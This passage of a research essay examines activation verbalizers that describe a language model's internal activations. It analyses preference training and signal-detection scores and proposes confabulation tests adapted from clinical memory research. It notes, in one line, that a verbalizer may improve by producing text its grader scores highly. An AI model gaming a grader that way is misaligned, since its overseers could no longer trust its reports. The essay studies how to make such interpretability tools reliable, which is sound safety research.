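Zhao and colleagues took a different approach with the inverter that writes out a text from its activation. They call the method AVPO, for activation verbalization through preference optimization. The inverter writes eight versions of each text, and each version gets a score

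$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A.$$

$G$ and $D$ measure how well another model can answer a question about the text's gist and one about a detail, using only the inverter's version. $A$ compares the set $S$ of names and numbers in the original with the set $T$ in the version:

$$A = \frac{2\,|S \cap T|}{|S| + |T|}.$$

If the original contains "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" and the version contains "Alice" and "London", one item matches and $A$ is 2/5. Training then makes the best version more likely relative to the worst. The researchers repeat this with new samples for several rounds.

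With an inverter built from Qwen3-4B and activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on questions about gist and detail rose from 0.39 to 0.62 after four rounds of training. In a smaller experiment, training on the good versions alone hardly helped, so the contrast between good and bad versions seems important. Some of the gain may come from learning to produce text that the grader scores highly, because Qwen3-32B provided the question scores in both training and this test. In a test on harmful requests, graded by a different model, an inverter built from Llama also got better at conveying what the user wanted, improving from 0.64 to 0.77.

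With AVPO, the Qwen3-4B inverter's outputs grew from 29 to 48 words on average, although more than a third of them became highly repetitive. The second model could answer 89 per cent of the questions from these outputs, down from 97 per cent.

Preference training also does not explain why the inverter invented so few patients' names in the medical summaries, since the rate was slightly lower before it (6 per cent) than after (10 per cent). Preference training raised the score for the main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51 but made other facts less accurate. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 96 to 70 per cent, the same as the second model scored with no text at all.

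### Better reading or fewer claims?

A verbalizer may make fewer false claims either because it reads the activation better or because it has become more cautious. In signal detection terms, the first is an increase in sensitivity and the second a stricter criterion.

| | True claims made | False claims made | Share true | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42 | 25 | 63% | 0.99 | −0.50 |
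| More cautious | 25 | 8 | 76% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Better at reading | 42 | 8 | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |

The share of true claims rises in both cases, but the cautious verbalizer makes 17 fewer true claims and is no better at separating true claims from false ones than before. Bazzani and Mossing's claim accuracy is also a share. It is the fraction of correct claims among those about the text that the judge could mark right or wrong, so it can rise when a readout simply makes fewer claims.

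Real readouts don't list the claims that the verbalizer left out, so researchers can't compute $d'$ from the text alone. They can supply a list of possible answers themselves, as Torrielli and colleagues did with the 20 secret words. Scoring the verbalizer's choices from the list before and after training would largely remove the effect of caution, because it has to pick one. If its accuracy on the list stayed the same while its false claims fell, only its criterion would have changed. A full test would also include questions that the activation can't answer.

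When no list is available, researchers can compare verbalizers at the same rate of answering. In Zhao and colleagues' medical summaries, the verbalizer trained with LatentQA gave the right name in 9 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 90 per cent. The inverter after preference training gave the right name in 3 per cent and a wrong one in 10 per cent. About 23 per cent of the inverter's names were therefore right, compared with 9 per cent of the LatentQA verbalizer's. This may not mean that the inverter reads activations better, because it named someone in only 13 per cent of cases. If we kept only the 13 per cent of LatentQA answers with the highest confidence, measured by agreement or answer probability, they might be just as accurate.

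It also helps to score specificity separately from hallucination. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, new training questions at first made the oracle hallucinate more, probably because it began to make more specific claims. After the other changes to the recipe, such as giving the oracle activations from several layers, it hallucinated less and was less vague than the original oracle, which caution alone would be unlikely to achieve.

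For free text, the most direct measure is the one Lek and colleagues used on pairs such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divide the probability of the right answer given the right text's readout by its probability given the other text's readout, then take the logarithm. A readout such as "someone lent a book" fits both texts equally well and scores zero, so a verbalizer can't raise this score just by becoming vaguer.

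Ordinary NLA training raised the score from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4, so these NLAs conveyed more about the particular text even as they invented more. Training with a judge could have the opposite effect, and a verbalizer that only became more cautious would make fewer false claims without improving its score.

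## How could the clinical tasks be turned into tests for verbalizers?

Four kinds of human test look worth adapting for verbalizers. Clinicians ask questions that hardly anyone could answer, and memory researchers use word lists that leave out the most obvious word. Schnider tested whether patients could set aside memories that no longer applied. Interviewers can compare what a person says freely with what they say after a leading question.

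Researchers have tested how activation oracles handle missing information and different wordings of a question, and have given the word lists directly to language models. Apart from those results, the designs for verbalizers are proposals, and their example scores are invented.

### The same words from two different problems

The closest test to an "I don't know" test is in a LessWrong post, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, an earlier version of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. The experimenters wrote a complete and an incomplete version of 25 problems. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 fragments of the target model's reasoning that could occur in either version, such as "No, because it's a", and had an oracle judge from the activations whether the problem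 lacked information.

The words were identical, so only the activations could reveal which version the model was working on. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate were therefore almost equal, which puts $d'$ within about 0.05 of zero. It never correctly named the missing item.

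This doesn't prove that the oracle missed information it could have read. The target model may not have detected that anything was missing, and an activation from such a short fragment may hold little information about the whole problem. In another test in the same post, the experimenters steered the target model towards pirates too slightly for a model reading its text to detect, but the oracle detected the change. *Building Better Activation Oracles* has since made "same words, different earlier text" a standard benchmark task, and its new training recipe raised the score considerably.

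### Questions that the activation can't answer

A proper "I don't know" item needs a fact that the activation can't contain. An activation depends only on the text up to its own position, so researchers could record it first and choose the fact afterwards. Suppose the target model reads that Anna has collected her conference badge. The researchers save the activation at the end of the sentence, and then a random-number generator picks the badge number. Any definite answer the verbalizer gives about the number is confabulated.

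Half of the texts should give the number before the point where the activation is taken. Otherwise, a verbalizer that never gives a definite answer would get a perfect score. A definite answer counts as a hit if the text gave a number and as a false alarm if it didn't, and researchers can compute $d'$ from the two rates. They should also count how many of the hits are correct, because a verbalizer might detect that the text gave a badge number without being able to identify which one.

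The fact must also be hard to predict. A question about the next word of a sentence wouldn't work, because the target model may already have computed a prediction, and a verbalizer that reports this prediction is working correctly.

The medical summaries that Zhao and colleagues used come close to this design, but every summary named the patient. The test can therefore show that a verbalizer got the name wrong, but not what it does when there is no name to find. Leaving the name out of half the summaries would fix this. Their controls suggest that asking for the name is fair, since a model given the full summary always got it right and a model given no text never made one up.

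Researchers could also keep the question and replace the activation with an average of activations from thousands of unrelated texts, which should retain little except what all text has in common. However, oracles and NLAs both rescale the vector they receive, which could amplify a faint trace of one topic to full strength. Using several averages from different samples would be safer. Names or numbers that the verbalizer gives for all of them are probably its defaults.

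Oracles have default answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that when an oracle was asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. The paper notes that the correct number may still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers.

*Committed Before Reasoning* measures an oracle's default answer. Its target model, Qwen3-8B, had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but Qwen nearly always recommended walking. As a control, the oracle received activations from unrelated prompts on topics such as philosophy and recipes, along with the question "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" It answered "drive" in 19 of the 23 cases where it gave a clear answer. In the real test, "drive" was therefore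 weak evidence of what Qwen would recommend, and "walk" was stronger evidence. Given activations from just before Qwen wrote its recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs.

A mismatched activation gives a finer comparison than an average. Researchers could compare the verbalizer's answers for two texts that differ only in the badge number, as with the two passages about different Korean kings.

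Lek and colleagues scored mismatched readouts in a similar way, using a judge that chose between two answers. Late in training, the right readout improved the judge's score by 0.31 to 0.49 nats compared with no readout, and the readout of a similar text worsened it by 0.91 to 1.86 nats. Part of this imbalance arises because the judge gave the right answer a probability of about one half without a readout, so the right readout could raise the score by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while a wrong one could lower it by any amount. A mismatch test should therefore report the gain and the loss separately.

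The clearest evidence against grounding would be a verbalizer that gives definite answers equally often whether or not the activation could contain them. But it might also do this because its training included few examples of answering "I don't know", which a patient knows is acceptable. Average activations are also unlike anything the verbalizer was trained on, so what it writes about them may not predict how it handles real ones.

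Training on these items could easily spoil them as tests. A verbalizer might learn to say "unknown" whenever someone asks about a badge, or to recognise an average vector, without becoming more careful about anything else. Rewarding it for changing its answer when the activation changes has a similar weakness, because it can invent a different answer to suit each topic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an attempt at reinforcement learning with a reward that included such a swap test. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and the researchers weren't confident that the oracle had become more useful.

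### Word lists with the theme word missing

People who study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember "sleep" too, even though it wasn't on the list. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) describes a version of this task for chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 12 word lists. The larger models did not falsely report the missing words. This isn't surprising, because the lists were in the models' input and the models could attend to every word.

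The result is different when a model can't access the earlier text directly. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) covers models that combine attention with a recurrent state, which compresses everything the model has read into a fixed set of numbers. The models correctly classified "sleep" as absent from the list when they could use only attention. They wrongly accepted it much more often when they could use only the recurrent state, but they still accepted hardly any absent words in a neutral control.

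A single activation also has a fixed size, so it may keep the theme of a list and lose the words. Even a simple comparison of vectors can produce the effect. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) tests all 24 published lists with a model that turns text into vectors for search, counting a word as remembered if its similarity score was above a threshold. At a threshold that excluded all unrelated words, 58 per cent of the missing theme words were counted as remembered, close to the human rate of about 55 per cent. The result might differ with another encoder, since this one was designed for sentences, but it shows that a verbalizer could name "sleep" because "sleep" is in the vector it received.

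In a version for verbalizers, the target model would read a new list of words and then a neutral sentence, and researchers would take the activation from the end of that sentence. They would then ask an oracle whether particular words were in the list. Some of these words would be from the list, some would be related words that were absent (the lures), and some would be unrelated. An NLA doesn't take questions, so researchers would instead count how often each word appears in repeated readouts.

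Each list needs two versions, one with the theme word and one with another related word in its place. A verbalizer might accept "sleep" more readily than "snooze" because it is more common, and comparing its answers about "sleep" across the two versions controls for that preference. Some lures could also be built from parts of words in the list. In the tests on hybrid models, a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight" led models with only the recurrent state to accept "sunlight".

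Suppose that an oracle accepts 70 per cent of the list words, 50 per cent of the related lures and 5 per cent of the unrelated words. These numbers are invented. The formula for sensitivity gives

$$d'_{\text{related}} = z(0.70) - z(0.50) = 0.524 - 0 \approx 0.52,$$

$$d'_{\text{unrelated}} = z(0.70) - z(0.05) = 0.524 + 1.645 \approx 2.17.$$

A $d'$ of 2.17 means that the oracle, choosing between a list word and an unrelated word, would pick the list word about 94 per cent of the time. Between a list word and a related lure, it would be right only about 64 per cent of the time. So it reads the theme of the list but very little of the detail. The difference between the two $d'$ values, about 1.64, measures how well it reads the theme, because related lures and unrelated words are both absent from the list but differ in whether they fit its theme.

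Other verbalizers could accept just as many list words and produce quite different patterns.

| Invented example | List words accepted | Related lures accepted | Unrelated words accepted | $d'_{\text{related}}$ | $d'_{\text{unrelated}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the theme only | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 2.17 |
| Reads the words | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.81 | 2.17 |
| Says yes to most things | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

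A test with only a few words would not distinguish them. With 20 independent items of each kind, the standard error of the 0.52 would be about 0.41, so the true value could easily be zero. With 100 of each, the standard error would be about 0.18. Words from the same list aren't independent, so researchers would need many lists. Some oracles, such as those built from Qwen, answer "No" to nearly everything. For these, researchers would have to rank the words by the relative probability of "Yes".

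### Who put the missing word there?

A verbalizer might wrongly accept "sleep" because the activation doesn't record whether the word was in the list, so researchers have to check that first. They could write a few hundred lists about sleep, include the word itself in half of them, and train a linear probe to tell the two halves apart. If the probe works on new lists, the activation records whether the word appeared, and a verbalizer that accepts "sleep" equally often for both halves is failing to read that information. If the probe fails, the activation may hold only the theme, and the verbalizer should output that it can't tell.

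The target model might also represent the absent word the same way it represents the words it read. To check, researchers could train another probe to recognise list words in general and see whether it gives "sleep" a similar score. If it does, the verbalizer's report would be grounded even though it is wrong about the text.

These probes can mislead too. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that probes identified a hidden word almost perfectly, but warns that they may have done so by recognising which fine-tuned model an activation came from. The other words should therefore vary from list to list, so that a probe can't succeed by recognising a particular list.

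Gong and colleagues' scoring step could provide a second check, because it measures how well a chosen phrase matches an activation. When they supplied the right concept, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of sentences, compared with 23 to 62 per cent when the method had to find it. The step could be used in the word-list test because researchers already know which word to look for. But a high score for "sleep" would show only that the activation represents the concept, as it should for any list of sleep-related words, even if "sleep" isn't on it. The wording of the question matters for the same reason. From the same activation, a verbalizer could be right to report that the text is about sleep but wrong to report that the list contains the word "sleep".

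The verbalizer test leaves out much of the human task. People study the list, wait, and then try to remember it, whereas a verbalizer has no study phase or delay and receives a compressed record of another model's processing of the list. Even in people, accepting related lures isn't a sign of confabulation.

The published lists are poor test material because verbalizers' training data probably covers them. A verbalizer that recognises the famous "sleep" list could reject "sleep" without reading the activation. Training verbalizers on new lists is also risky, because they may learn not to name a word even when the activation contains it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* trained oracles on models that were hiding a word. When tested on models trained to give hints about their word, an ordinary oracle named the word in 94 per cent of cases. An oracle trained on a model with a different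 secret word did so in 71 per cent, and one trained on a model with the same word in only 35 per cent, although probes could still find the word inside the oracle.

A verbalizer trained only on lists that omit their theme word might similarly learn never to report theme words. It would give fewer false alarms but would also miss "sleep" in the lists that do contain it, so testing it on both versions of each list would reveal the problem.

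### A meeting that moved from Tuesday to Thursday

Some patients report facts that used to be true. Kopelman's patient C, whom doctors examined in the early 2000s, thought Margaret Thatcher was still prime minister and referred to the American president as "that jolly joker, Carter". He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, a job he had held 30 years earlier. But in an interview about his own life, C got full marks for facts from childhood and none for recent ones, so he may not have retained the newer facts. In Schnider's picture task, by contrast, patients see both runs of pictures and have to sense which one is current.

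A short text can set up the same contrast. Researchers give the target model a text in which a meeting is set for Tuesday, someone books a room, and the meeting is moved to Thursday. They add a few neutral sentences and take the activation at the end. They then ask the verbalizer when the meeting is and sort its answers into Thursday, Tuesday, another day, and no answer.

The neutral sentences matter because oracles tend to pick up nearby words. In one test, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* edited 15 pieces of the target model's reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, but kept the words the oracle read the same. Every time the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before those words. In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic method with a check of the last digit.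 The oracle's answer changed to match, but the phrase "units digit" came immediately before the words it read.

The text should also make the target model likely to represent the day. It could end as someone is about to write the meeting's day on the door, and researchers could take the activation just before the day would appear.

A verbalizer might say "Tuesday" only because the word is in the text. As a control, some texts would mention Tuesday as the day of something else, such as a dentist's appointment, and give the meeting as Thursday from the start. The score is then

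$$S = P(\text{"Tuesday"} \mid \text{meeting moved from Tuesday}) - P(\text{"Tuesday"} \mid \text{dentist on Tuesday}).$$

If a verbalizer answers "Tuesday" 35 per cent of the time after the meeting is moved and 15 per cent of the time in the control, $S$ is 0.20. The verbalizer mixes up days in general, and does so more often when the meeting has an old date. The test should swap the days across texts so that a preference for Tuesday doesn't affect the result.

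Researchers would also need to ask the target model for the day and train a probe to read it from the activations. If both give Thursday and the verbalizer keeps outputting Tuesday, its claim about the current day is ungrounded, even if it did read "Tuesday" in the activation. If the target model also gives Tuesday, the verbalizer may be accurately reporting the model's mistake.

However, the target model's answer doesn't always reflect what its activations contain. In the tests on invented people in *Activation Oracles*, some oracles did better on yes/no questions than the target models that had learned the facts. A probe is therefore useful even when the target model gets the day wrong.

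In six of the car-wash test's runs, Qwen eventually recommended driving, but in five of those the oracle answered "walk" just before the recommendation. *Committed Before Reasoning* suggests that walking was the model's default and that longer reasoning sometimes overrode it late. The oracle may have correctly reported a leaning the model still had, or it may have reported one the model had already dropped. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it had only six such runs and no probe.

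This version keeps the confusion between old and current information but leaves out acting on that confusion, which set Schnider's patients apart. It also adds a possible source of error, because either the target model or the verbalizer could fail to discard the old day.

If developers trained a verbalizer on these texts, it could learn to report whichever day the text mentions last. Some items should therefore put the old day at the end, as in "The meeting is on Thursday, not on Tuesday as first planned." Others could describe a meeting that moves to a new day and then returns to the original one.

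### Free reports, neutral questions and leading questions

Researchers can test how much the question affects the answer by giving a verbalizer the same activation several times and changing only the request. For the text about the meeting, they might first ask for a general description, then "What day is the meeting?", and finally "The meeting is on Friday, isn't it?" If the text never mentions Friday, they can measure how far the verbalizer follows the cue by how much more often it answers "Friday" to the leading question than to the neutral one.

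The order of questions matters when an examiner interviews patients, because they may carry a suggestion from one question into the next. A verbalizer can start afresh for each question, and researchers should have it do so. They also should not tell it during the test whether its answers are right. When Ranjan and colleagues gave chat models such feedback in a long conversation, the odds that a model would fail to copy a word correctly rose almost fourfold.

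The closest existing test is the part of the car-wash experiment where Qwen had already written its recommendation to walk. Rewording the open question raised the oracle's score from 2 to 7 out of 16, and asking "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" raised it to 11.

The last question supplies both the right word and the wrong one, and the oracle's default was "drive", so the improvement suggests that naming the options helped the oracle report something it had read. *current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a similar benefit on 15 multiple-choice questions about why a model was changing its reasoning. An oracle got 66 per cent right, compared with 47 per cent for a language model that saw only the words at that point, but the difference is only about three answers.

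None of the car-wash questions suggested a wrong answer, so they don't measure how easily a false suggestion misleads the oracle. But even a neutral question's wording can affect the answer. In the game with secret words, Torrielli and colleagues found that some wrong answers copied a word from the prompt that the target model had received, and others copied a word from the question, as an oracle would if it answered "secret" to "What is the secret word?" Each neutral question should therefore come in several wordings that share as few words as possible.

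A full test would suggest the right day as often as a wrong one. Agreement with a right suggestion counts as a hit, and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm. If an oracle agrees with 90 per cent of right suggestions and 80 per cent of wrong ones, its $d'$ is 0.44 and its criterion is −1.06. It gets a little information about the day from the activation but agrees with most suggestions, right or wrong. A verbalizer that agrees equally often with right and wrong suggestions isn't using the activation to tell them apart.

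Because NLAs don't take a question, researchers could test them by writing the start of the readout, such as "The text describes a meeting on Friday", and seeing whether the verbalizer continues as if that were true. They would need to compare the result with a neutral opening, such as "The text describes a meeting on". Supplying the opening departs further from an NLA's normal use than a leading question does from an oracle's, so the two scores wouldn't be comparable.

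A person may accept a suggestion out of politeness, or because the examiner seems to know the answer. A verbalizer may have learned to agree if most of its training questions assumed something true. The test can show how strongly the cue affects the answer, but not whether either human reason has a counterpart in the verbalizer.

Training a verbalizer to resist false suggestions could teach it to contradict every suggestion. It would then appear to have stopped following suggestions, but its answers would still depend on the question. Including correct suggestions in the test would reveal this, because the verbalizer would reject those too.

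### Combining the results

A wrong answer on one test can have several causes, but each cause should leave a different pattern across all four.

| What the verbalizer relies on | Questions without an answer | Word lists | Moved meeting | Leading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in the activation | Answers when the fact is there and declines when it isn't | Rejects related and unrelated words | Gives the current day | Keeps its answer |
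| Gist in the activation | Invents details that suit the topic | Accepts related words only | Knows there is a meeting but mixes up the days | Keeps the topic but changes the detail |
| Its own knowledge | Gives a typical or famous answer | Accepts typical words for the theme, whichever version of the list it gets | Gives a usual day for meetings | Resists suggestions that clash with what it knows |
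| The cue | Answers whatever the question assumes | Accepts most words it is asked about | Gives the day that the question mentions | Agrees |

The verbalizer's own knowledge is the hardest of these to isolate. Asking the questions without an activation detects some of it. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle, asked what Qwen was concealing about subjects the Chinese government censors, sometimes revealed more about Tiananmen Square and Falun Gong without activations than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen and already knew the facts, and its training seemed to have weakened the censorship.

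But a verbalizer can also read a name from the activation and add a typical fact about it, and a run without activations won't reveal that. Some texts should therefore contain unexpected facts, such as a Korean restaurant with a Portuguese owner. If the verbalizer outputs that the owner is Korean, it has probably combined the topic with a stereotype. The stereotype could still come from the target model, as in the tests with shuffled facts about invented people, so this test too would need a probe for the owner's nationality.

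Suppose a verbalizer has the word-list scores from the worked example, invents a badge number as often as it reports a real one, and gives the expected nationality in 60 per cent of the texts that state a different one. It also answers "Friday" 50 per cent of the time when someone suggests Friday, up from 5 per cent. An auditor could reasonably trust what it says about a text's subject, but would want other evidence for names, dates and numbers, and should avoid questions that contain a possible answer.

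Such a profile may not carry over to other content. Torrielli and colleagues found that an oracle's accuracy could differ tenfold between one secret word and another, so a verbalizer that reads days of the week well may be unable to read badge numbers. The tests also have to use the same number of activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, oracles hallucinated less as they received activations from more positions, so a difference in the number of activations could by itself produce an apparent difference between two tests.

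Running the tests together also makes some effects of training easier to spot. A verbalizer that has only learned to answer "no" or "unknown" will make fewer false alarms on the word lists and the badge questions, but it will also miss words that were in the lists, fail to give badge numbers it used to report, and reject correct suggestions.
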